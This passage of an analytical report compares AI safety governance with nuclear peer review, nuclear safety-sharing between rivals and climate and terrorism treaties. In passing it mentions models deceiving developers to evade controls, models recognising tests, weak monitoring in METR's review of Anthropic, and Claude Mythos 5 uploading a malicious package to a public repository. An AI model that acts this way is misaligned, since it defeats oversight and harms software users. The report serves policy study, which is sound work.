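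Legal duties to report are narrower. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The definition mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to evade controls. A break-in during a test would probably not qualify if it injured nobody, even though it may be as informative as the Ignalina result. Governments have also begun to set up their own channels, including one between the United States and China for AI incidents, and November's Paris Call includes a promise of shared alerts.

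### Outside reviewers and auditors for AI

In October 2026, METR went further than an incident report by reviewing Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

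METR also considered examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An outside reader could not have learned this from the public report alone. METR's review differs from the nuclear ones mainly in who reads it and what happens next:

| | INPO | WANO | METR's October 2026 review |
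|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | INPO staff and people from other utilities | An international team from other operators | An independent research organisation |
| What they examine | The plant, its records and its staff at work | The same, and since 2011 some design matters | The company's risk report and some unpublished examples |
| Who reads the result | The utility; all chief executives hear the grades | The operator; its rating is confidential | The public, apart from withheld material |
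| What pressure follows | Peers, insurance premiums and the regulator | Follow-up visits and the operator's board | Mainly publicity |

The White House wants outside audits at more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards. INPO also lacked a settled inspection process for its first few years. But the AI companies' auditors will be less independent than INPO's inspectors if each company can choose and replace its own.

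### Competition and shared reputation

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article for Live Science, Akhil Bhardwaj applies Rees's idea to AI. He argues that the largest AI companies are hostages of one another and could regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. One reason he gives is that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. American utilities were not in such a race in 1979, because most of them were regional monopolies with regulated prices. A well-run plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Pennsylvania. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, so a company that delays a release to fix a problem may lose business to one that doesn't.

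INPO is voluntary, and the industry's shared reputation has not persuaded every nuclear company to join. Several reactor startups are reluctant. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one takes part in INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others have not ruled it out, and Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed, hopes to join. A consultant told Camacho that newcomers have not yet seen what INPO does for reliability and are more likely to regard it as red tape. An AI equivalent might similarly attract the most careful laboratories first, although the others would benefit more from reviews.

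The INPO model can be harder to apply when members compete, as they do in the oil industry. *Changing Business as Usual* recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling but said there would be difficulties. Oil companies used more varied technology than nuclear operators, worried about revealing trade secrets to rivals, and would want assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. It also said the institute must be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but in 2011 the lobby group itself set up the Center for Offshore Safety.

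Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, is another cautionary example. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its American members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members. Companies with poor records may have joined to improve their image, and the programme had little power to punish them at the time.

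Trade secrets are a greater obstacle to sharing safety lessons in AI than in nuclear power. Utilities buy reactors from a few suppliers, so they gain little by hiding how they maintain a pump. An AI laboratory's training methods are a large part of its advantage over competitors, and a detailed account of a safety failure may reveal them. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a company that shares it may help a rival. INPO removes the plant's name before it circulates a lesson, but AI laboratories could often guess which of their few competitors had the problem.

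In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks that analysts have neglected the comparison between nuclear and AI safety. Gibbons also points out that the heads of AI companies make decisions that could harm millions of people later, when others misuse a released model. This limits what operators can teach one another. A utility runs its own reactor, so better operating practice directly reduces the risk. An AI company can improve its own tests and monitoring, but it cannot control how others use weights it has published.

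### Liability and measurement

American nuclear operators also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant carries its own liability insurance. If an accident costs more than this covers, every reactor owner must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a strong reason to care about the worst-run plant. The law also limits the industry's total liability, which critics regard as a subsidy.

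AI developers have no comparable pool. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes one way to start. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit and would have to insure against that liability. Insurers would then have reason to monitor the companies and advise them on preventing losses. Setting premiums would be difficult. The nuclear insurer can use INPO's grades, which rest on decades of inspections, but an AI insurer would have few past accidents to learn from and no accepted grades.

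Nuclear operators agree on much of what to measure. An automatic reactor shutdown is a clear event to count, and a dosimeter records how much radiation a worker received. These figures do not capture every danger, as Fukushima showed, but operators can use them to see whether a plant is improving and how it compares with others. Hatz records disagreement about the risks themselves as one objection to the nuclear analogy. AI companies can count break-ins or refused requests, but a low count may mean only that the tests were easy or that the model recognised them as tests. Even with access to unpublished evidence, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk at Anthropic if there had been one.

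## How military rivals share safety technology

Companies that run nuclear power plants can be frank with one another because none of them gains from an accident at another's plant. A government with nuclear weapons has a similar interest in preventing accidents abroad, but the weapons it helps to make safer may be aimed at its own cities. The United States has considered helping the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan in this way, with mixed results. In September 2026 it agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so the two governments now face some of the same choices with AI.

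### Why help an enemy

A missile launched by a rogue officer would do as much damage as one ordered by the enemy's leaders, and the country under attack would have only minutes to work out which it was. A stolen bomb could go off anywhere. A permissive action link (PAL) reduces both dangers, because nobody can use the weapon without a code that senior commanders keep separate from it. A PAL makes little difference to what the enemy can do in a deliberate war, since leaders who want to fire can release the code.

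Some fear that sharing such devices rewards countries for building the bomb. A government considering a weapon may conclude that the great powers will object at first and then help it manage the consequences. The NPT's ban on helping non-nuclear-weapon states get the bomb may also prevent sharing, since it is debatable whether a lock counts as help.

Another fear is that safer weapons encourage riskier deployment. Outside analysts think Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which makes an unauthorised launch very difficult. With reliable locks, its generals might be willing to keep assembled weapons in the field. If a hypothetical country has 100 weapons ready to fire, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of unauthorised use per year, the total risk is about 1 per cent a year. Locks that halve the chance for each weapon cut the total to about 0.5 per cent. But if the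 locks make the generals confident enough to keep 300 weapons ready, the total rises to about 1.5 per cent, which is higher than it was without locks.

### Ding's theory

Political drawbacks like these are the usual explanation for why states share nuclear safety technology in some cases and not others. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that the complexity of the technology matters too. Engineers can reproduce a simple device from the idea alone. Once they learn that a rival has put a combination lock in the circuit that arms a weapon, they can design their own lock from their own parts, without the rival's drawings.

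Complex devices depend on tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. To pass it on, engineers from both countries have to work together repeatedly. Those giving advice must reveal enough to be useful without exposing how their own weapons work, and those receiving it must believe that it contains no trap. Ding expects this kind of cooperation only where the engineers have had enough contact to trust each other.

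He tests the theory on four cases. In all of them, the other country already had nuclear weapons and the United States was the potential giver, so differences between givers cannot explain the results. The cases differ in how complex the technology was and how well the engineers knew each other. Russia and China are especially useful to compare because the same American laboratories approached both in the same decade.

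### The Soviet Union and the early lock

In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found a lone American sentry guarding allied aircraft that carried American nuclear bombs. Agnew encouraged engineers at another weapons laboratory, Sandia, to develop a coded switch, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe. The early locks were electromechanical and kept the arming circuit disconnected until someone entered the correct code.

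In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described permissive action links (PALs) in a public speech in Michigan. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to copy these locks, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) attributes this cooperation to the clear benefit for both sides and to the simplicity of early PALs, which the Americans could explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Soviet engineers built their own locks, but it is hard to establish how much they relied on the American information.

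Later American PALs would be much harder to share in a speech. They accept codes of up to 12 digits, disable the weapon after several wrong guesses, and sit deep inside the warhead so that a thief cannot easily bypass them. Explaining how they resist tampering would also reveal a good deal about the warhead.

### Russia and Pakistan

American and Soviet weapons scientists began working together in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to try out methods for verifying a treaty. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, American and Russian weapons laboratories started a much wider programme. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited its Russian equivalent in 1992, as he recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Russia had inherited a huge arsenal in the middle of an economic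 collapse, and the United States paid for much of the work to secure it.

The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange grew out of these contacts in 1994. American and Russian scientists worked together on storing and monitoring bomb material and on verifying that warheads had been dismantled. They agreed beforehand on what they could discuss, and concentrated on procedures and general techniques rather than the design of particular warheads. Ding follows the case until 2007 and treats it as a successful example of sharing complex technology. Hecker emphasises that the two sides met as peers. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither expected to learn the basics of bomb design from the other.

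Pakistan tested its first nuclear bombs in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might steal one, so they gave Pakistan basic security help as part of a package worth about $100 million. The help included helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and training, according to a 2007 report by David Sanger and William Broad in The New York Times. The United States did not provide PALs. American officials feared revealing too much about their own weapons, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs. The two countries shared basic security equipment but not warhead locks under the same political conditions, which is good evidence for Ding's distinction.

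### China and the Cox report

Ding's Chinese case runs from 1990 to 1999, but Hecker's history begins earlier. In 1982 Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, became the first Western visitor to China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying the NPT did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. It was also a debatable reading of the treaty. The ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear-weapon states, and China already qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it had tested a bomb in 1964.

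Contacts between the laboratories continued. Los Alamos scientists visited Lop Nur in 1990, and Chinese weapons officials toured all three American weapons laboratories in February 1994. Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling. Its designs apparently lacked "one-point safety", which ensures that a weapon produces no significant nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive is accidentally set off at a single point. In October 1994 Hecker led a delegation to the China Academy of Engineering Physics in Mianyang, which develops China's nuclear weapons. His hosts were particularly interested in working on weapon safety and security.

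The State Department approved cooperation in July 1994 but restricted it to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six American agencies supervised the scientists. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. Hecker writes that Los Alamos had meanwhile lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists. He later learned that only about 100 of the Chinese academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material, so the permitted topic was of little interest to most of the people he wanted to reach.

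The programme ended because of a congressional investigation. In 1998 a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox began investigating whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, then turned to spying at the weapons laboratories. In its 1999 report, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. A separate expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but thought it had probably used them to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also advised against abandoning scientific contacts, but Congress and the agencies discouraged them anyway, and China stopped dealing with the laboratories.

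In 2004, China was willing to resume the exchange between the weapons laboratories if the United States stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the exchange never restarted. Civilian cooperation did better for a time. The two governments opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. NTI helped hold unofficial talks between experts at the centre in July 2026.

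### Does complexity explain the results?

| Case | Technology | Contact between engineers | Treaty position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple locks | Very little | No NPT yet | The idea crossed |
| China, 1990–99 | Warhead safety; protection of material | Growing, but closely supervised | Recognised nuclear-weapon state | Some work on material; stopped in 1999 |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and monitoring | Extensive | Recognised nuclear-weapon state | The exchange lasted over a decade |
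| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Basic site security; advanced locks | Little | Outside the NPT | Basic aid, but no locks |

Hostility alone does not explain this pattern. The Soviet Union, the most dangerous enemy of the four, learned about the locks within months of a near-war, while Pakistan, an American partner after 2001, did not get them. The size of the danger does not explain it either, since Washington was extremely worried about theft in Pakistan but still offered only basic help.

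The NPT is a stronger rival explanation. It did not exist in 1962, it recognises Russia as a nuclear-weapon state, and it gives American officials a reason to refuse Pakistan. It fits every case except China, and officials cited it even there. China's relative weakness may also have mattered. China had carried out only 45 or 46 nuclear tests, so American officials could reasonably expect it to learn more from an exchange than Russia would.

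Ding's explanation fits all four results, but Hecker's account complicates the Chinese case. Los Alamos had been in contact with Chinese weapons scientists for about as long as with Soviet ones, and the Chinese had already let American visitors into their test site. The scientists seem to have trusted each other more than their governments did. American agencies narrowed the programme, and a political scandal ended it. Long joint work might have made the programme easier to defend, as Ding's theory implies, but the scientists needed political permission to do that work. Hecker is not a neutral witness, since he directed Los Alamos for most of the period covered by the spying allegations. There are only four cases and at least as many plausible causes, so complexity is best seen as one important obstacle among several.

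The refusal did not isolate China either. Hecker found Russian sources describing cooperation between Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories from the early 1990s, and a 2020 letter from the head of the Chinese academy indicated that it was continuing. These sources hardly mention safety or security. Hecker and his colleagues suspected as early as 1994 that Russia had helped China with PALs, but he offers no proof.

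### AI methods on either side of the line

Some AI safety methods resemble the early lock in that a rival laboratory could apply them to its own systems without seeing anyone else's. A developer can explain in a few pages how to put a separate classifier in front of a model, why two people should approve any copying of the weights, or what an incident report should contain. AI researchers already publish much of this work, whereas the US government had to decide to discuss PALs.

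Sharing other methods could reveal secrets, as with the later lock. A laboratory helping a rival protect its model weights from professional spies might have to describe its own defences and their weak points. Experts might have to discuss how to make biological weapons in order to show that a test for them measures the danger. A method for making a model refuse harmful requests may also depend on training details that the company considers trade secrets. The recipient would have reason to worry too, since shared software could contain a backdoor. Pakistani officials had a similar fear about American locks.

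Whether a subject is safe to share often depends on how much detail the participants go into. Bucknall and colleagues suggest, for example, that countries could agree on standards for securing model weights, and on ways for outsiders to check that they are met, while each laboratory keeps its actual security measures confidential. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from permissive action links (PALs). It recommends concentrating on risk management protocols or incident reporting, because technical cooperation might also advance Chinese capabilities. It adds that experts who have already worked together will find it easier to cooperate later.

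Much of the contact between rivals on AI takes place in universities. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than those in any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Governments have had much less contact. Much of the tacit knowledge about frontier models also belongs to competing companies, whereas the weapons scientists Ding describes worked for the governments that wanted the exchange.

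### How safety training can make a model more capable

A permissive action link (PAL) does not make a bomb more powerful, but some AI safety research does make models more capable, a side effect known as a capability externality. The best-known example is training on human feedback, which Bucknall and colleagues mention briefly.

The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts those choices:

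P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Next, the developer trains the original model to produce answers with high scores:

Goal = average r − β × (distance from the original model)

The last term penalises the model for drifting too far from ordinary text, since it might otherwise find strange answers that score well but nobody would want. β sets the size of the penalty.

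Training a model with human feedback makes it more likely to do what people ask and less likely to produce something offensive, but it also makes the model much more useful. OpenAI researchers reported both effects in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Their trained models produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. People also preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so on the requests tested, the training helped users more than making the model over 100 times larger. A country that shared this method to make a rival's AI safer would also make that AI much more useful.

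This problem also arises in the nuclear field. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. That same week, without the visitors' knowledge, China carried out a test. According to a book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, the test was meant to demonstrate the principles of advanced warheads that would later allow China to put several on one missile. Zhang writes that the tests of that decade led to warheads that were lighter and smaller as well as safer.

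Hecker thinks Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories organised their research. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. Export lists are a poor way to catch this kind of transfer because it can happen through harmless joint work on lasers or materials. AI researchers who run experiments together could likewise learn how the other side chooses problems, checks results and uses its computing power, even if nobody shares code.

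Safety work can also help a rival by making its systems good enough to use. A company may hold back an unreliable model and release it once a new technique has fixed the worst faults. This resembles the fear that generals would deploy more nuclear weapons if the weapons had permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks, but a company might release its model to millions of customers.

### Comparing four areas of research

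Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal sensitive information, or give somebody an opportunity to do harm. They assess four areas of research against each risk:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
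|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of claims about AI | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible, for example through details of chips or data-centre security | A hidden flaw could let a cheat appear honest |
| Protocols and best practices | Unlikely | Minimal | Little, if the text stays general | A country could tilt standards in its own favour |
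| Infrastructure, such as shared software and computing power | Possible, though probably a small effect | Possible, but both sides have the same tools | Possible if it builds on national systems | Considerable, through tampering or misuse |
| Evaluation of models | Mostly indirect | Possible through methods for getting the best performance from a model | Serious for cyberattacks; slight for bias | Small for shared test questions; larger for joint testing |

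Bucknall and colleagues favour cooperation on verification and protocols. Verification often means confirming something that a developer has already declared, such as how much computing power a training run used, which does not make anyone's model better. The designers of a verification system can also limit what inspectors see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory to take pictures, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To guard against hidden flaws in verification tools, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find weaknesses. Rivals would also be more likely to accept the results of a tool they had built together.

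Protocols are low-risk to share because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. They could cover how companies set danger thresholds, what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about one. A careless laboratory will not learn much from such protocols, though they may still be valuable if they commit it to precautions it already understands but has not taken.

Evaluation methods are harder to share because a good test is meant to measure the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers need such techniques to avoid underestimating a model, but developers can also use them to improve one. A reliable measure of a dangerous ability would also give anyone who wanted that ability a score to optimize. Tests for false or biased answers raise fewer of these problems.

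The comparison helps rule out bad projects, but Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave the benefits of each area for others to study, so their ranking cannot show where cooperation would do the most good. They also do not suggest avoiding infrastructure or evaluation altogether. The Chinese laboratory exchange shows the danger of choosing topics by risk alone. American agencies picked the least sensitive subject, and the scientists lost touch with most of the people who built the weapons.

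### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

The American and Chinese governments had only recently begun talking about AI when they turned to these questions. They held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), President Trump and Xi discussed regulating AI at a summit in May 2026, and this led to plans for the first dialogue on the subject under Trump.

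On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The discussion did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week, and the American side then published its own account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to call the technology "super intelligence". They also agreed on a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

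Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings, while accepting that the countries would keep competing. Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails that might threaten the American lead.

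By the time Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November, he was saying they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would be much broader than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but no written statement released after the talks contained it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). An official's description of a private conversation is weak evidence of a commitment, because the other government can later say it understood the conversation differently.

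The White House's September announcement gives the channel a firmer basis, but several basic points are undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear what counts as a serious incident. For example, when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, programmers in China could in principle have downloaded it. It is unclear whether the American government would have had to warn China, or how quickly Anthropic would have had to tell the American government.

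The United States and the Soviet Union settled the details of their hotline in writing when they set it up in June 1963. The agreement specified a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a backup radio link through Tangier, and it made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. A further agreement in 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents similarly lists the facilities and activities it covers. AI negotiators have a harder job, because an AI incident may consist of a model doing something unexpected that has not yet hurt anyone, and because a full description of it may reveal what the model can do.

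On Ding's theory, the alert channel should be the easier part of the plan, since officials can send a warning without explaining how the model works. An exchange of testing practices could begin with general advice but would get harder as the experts moved towards methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Regular contact might also help with alerts, because officials who receive a warning must decide whether to believe it.

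The plan is also vulnerable to politics, as the Chinese laboratory exchange was in the 1990s. Keeping chip controls out of the September discussion probably made agreement easier, but the laboratory exchange left out weapons technology and still ended over allegations of nuclear spying. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Department of Energy of allowing research collaborations that help China's military and technological rise. Hecker thinks it is alarmingly similar to the Cox report.

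## Why climate and terrorism are hard to coordinate on, and which of them AI resembles

Even if the American and Chinese presidents agree in November 2026 that AI needs guardrails, that might not give either government a reason to hold back its own companies. Similarly, almost all governments have long accepted that climate change and terrorism are dangerous, yet global emissions are still close to a record high, and UN members have been negotiating a general treaty against terrorism since the 1990s without finishing it.

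The economist Scott Barrett explains such failures by what each country gains or loses from acting. In *Why cooperate?* (2007), he sorts global public goods by how countries' efforts combine. These goods benefit every country, whether or not it helped pay for them. Some can be provided by one country alone, as when a missile diverts an asteroid. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the total effort of all countries. Other goods depend on whichever country does least.

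### Free-riding and weakest links

Free-riding means benefiting from others' effort without contributing. Suppose there are *n* countries, and a unit of effort by any one of them costs that country *c* and gives every country, itself included, a benefit *b*. A country that acts alone gets *b* − *c*. If all *n* act, each gets *nb* − *c*. When *b* is less than *c* but *nb* is more than *c*, every country would gain if all acted, but none has a reason to act alone.

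For example, take ten countries, a cost of 5 and a benefit of 1:

| Who contributes | What a contributor gets | What a free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| One country | 1 − 5 = −4 | 1 |
| Six countries | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 |
| All ten | 10 − 5 = 5 | – |

A country that stops contributing saves 5 and loses 1, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett (1999) writes that if the players face it only once, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good".

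A treaty can help a little. Suppose six of the countries agree to contribute for as long as all six do. If one leaves, the other five would only break even by contributing and would have no reason to continue, so the leaver would lose the 1 it was getting. But if a seventh country joined, it could then leave and get 6 instead of 2, because the other six would keep contributing. The treaty therefore stops growing at six members, and the ten countries together get 30 out of a possible 50. In Barrett's models, a voluntary treaty often either attracts few members or requires little of them.

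In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety is set by the lowest effort any country makes. Suppose each of ten countries chooses a level of effort from 0 to 10, loses 1 for each level it chooses, and gains 2 for each level that all ten reach. If the other nine choose 7, a country that also chooses 7 gets 14 − 7 = 7, but it would get only 6 by choosing 6 or 8. Each country does best by matching the others, so none has a reason to cheat, but all ten could easily get stuck at 2.

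They may also get stuck because one country cannot afford more. If it can manage only level 2, the other nine have no reason to exceed that, and each gets 2 instead of 10. Together they lose 72, so it would be well worth paying the 8 needed to bring the tenth country up to their level. Similarly, rich countries helped pay to eradicate smallpox in the poorest countries because they could not safely stop vaccinating their own people until the disease was gone there.

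Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, finds that states struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but coordinate relatively easily. Free-rider problems require enforcement because a country gains by breaking its promise. In a weakest-link problem, countries mainly need assurance that others will do their part, and help if they can't do their own.

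### Climate agreements

Climate change is the standard example of free-riding. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever somebody emits it, so a country that cuts emissions pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. Nearly every government accepted the danger in a 1992 UN convention. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol then required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–12, but set no targets for China and India. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against a treaty on such terms, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Canada ratified it, but its emissions rose far above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving. The penalty for missing a target was a stricter target in the next period, which a country could avoid by not taking part in that period.

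Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. These terms attracted almost every country, but the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that the latest American withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of progress in limiting warming.

UNEP's 2026 report compares what countries have pledged with what they would have to do to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives the figures, all relative to emissions in 2025:

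| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut needed | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if countries keep all their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

The difference in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the 58.4 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the pledges would lead to about 2.6°C of warming this century and current policies to 2.8°C.

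Climate policy has still achieved something. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 but only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Germany subsidised solar panels early on, and China later made them very cheaply, both partly to build their own industries. Many countries now install them because they are the cheapest source of electricity. In the model, cheaper technology reduces *c*, and once *c* is lower than *b*, a country will act without a treaty.

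### The Montreal Protocol and climate clubs

The 1987 Montreal Protocol also deals with gases that do the same harm wherever someone releases them, but it has been far more successful. It first required cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments later strengthened it into a near-total ban. Every UN member has joined, production of the gases it originally covered has fallen by about 99 per cent, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

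One reason is that the largest producer would have gained from acting alone. According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, American officials estimated that phasing out CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion. They estimated that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion even if nobody else joined, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, and about $3.6 trillion if others did. For the United States, *b* was much larger than *c*. The industry was also small, and companies such as DuPont expected to sell the replacements.

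The treaty also gave other countries reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs, or many products containing them, with outsiders. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that with this restriction, once enough countries had joined, a country lost more by staying out than by joining. Rich members also paid the extra costs of poorer ones. Cheating was detectable too. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and measurements soon traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again within about a year.

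The economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade in the same way against global warming. *Climate Clubs* (2015) describes a group of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the example above, contributing leaves a country 4 worse off than free-riding, so it would join if the tariff cost it more than 4. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions and found that tariffs of a few per cent could sustain a large club at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but that a price of $100 was much harder to sustain. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace would apply similar pressure with chips instead of tariffs.

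Trade threats can also work against cooperation. In October 2025, governments were about to vote on a carbon price for international shipping. The United States threatened countries that supported the price with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and governments postponed the decision for a year. A club has to be economically stronger than the countries outside it, which is much easier when the United States is a member.

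### What states did agree on against terrorism

India proposed a comprehensive UN convention against terrorism in 1996. Negotiators agreed on most of the text, but not on whom it should cover. Many Muslim-majority states wanted to exempt people fighting foreign occupation, while other governments wanted to exempt the official actions of their own armed forces. Each exemption would protect people another government considers terrorists. Governments can all condemn terrorism in general because doing so doesn't require them to agree on who counts as a terrorist.

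Governments made more progress when they adopted separate treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking, bombing and terrorist financing without agreeing on a general definition of terrorism. The 2005 nuclear terrorism convention bans private individuals from possessing radioactive material or attacking a nuclear plant in order to cause death or serious damage. It exempts the activities of armed forces during a conflict and takes no position on whether states may lawfully use nuclear weapons.

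The UN Security Council acted more quickly, adopting Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution requires every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' money and deny them refuge, but it does not define terrorism. In 2004, after the exposure of the Khan network, Resolution 1540 required every state to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to guard and account for related materials. None of the five permanent members wanted such groups to have these weapons, so none vetoed it. Military rivals have also found it easiest to cooperate on threats of this kind.

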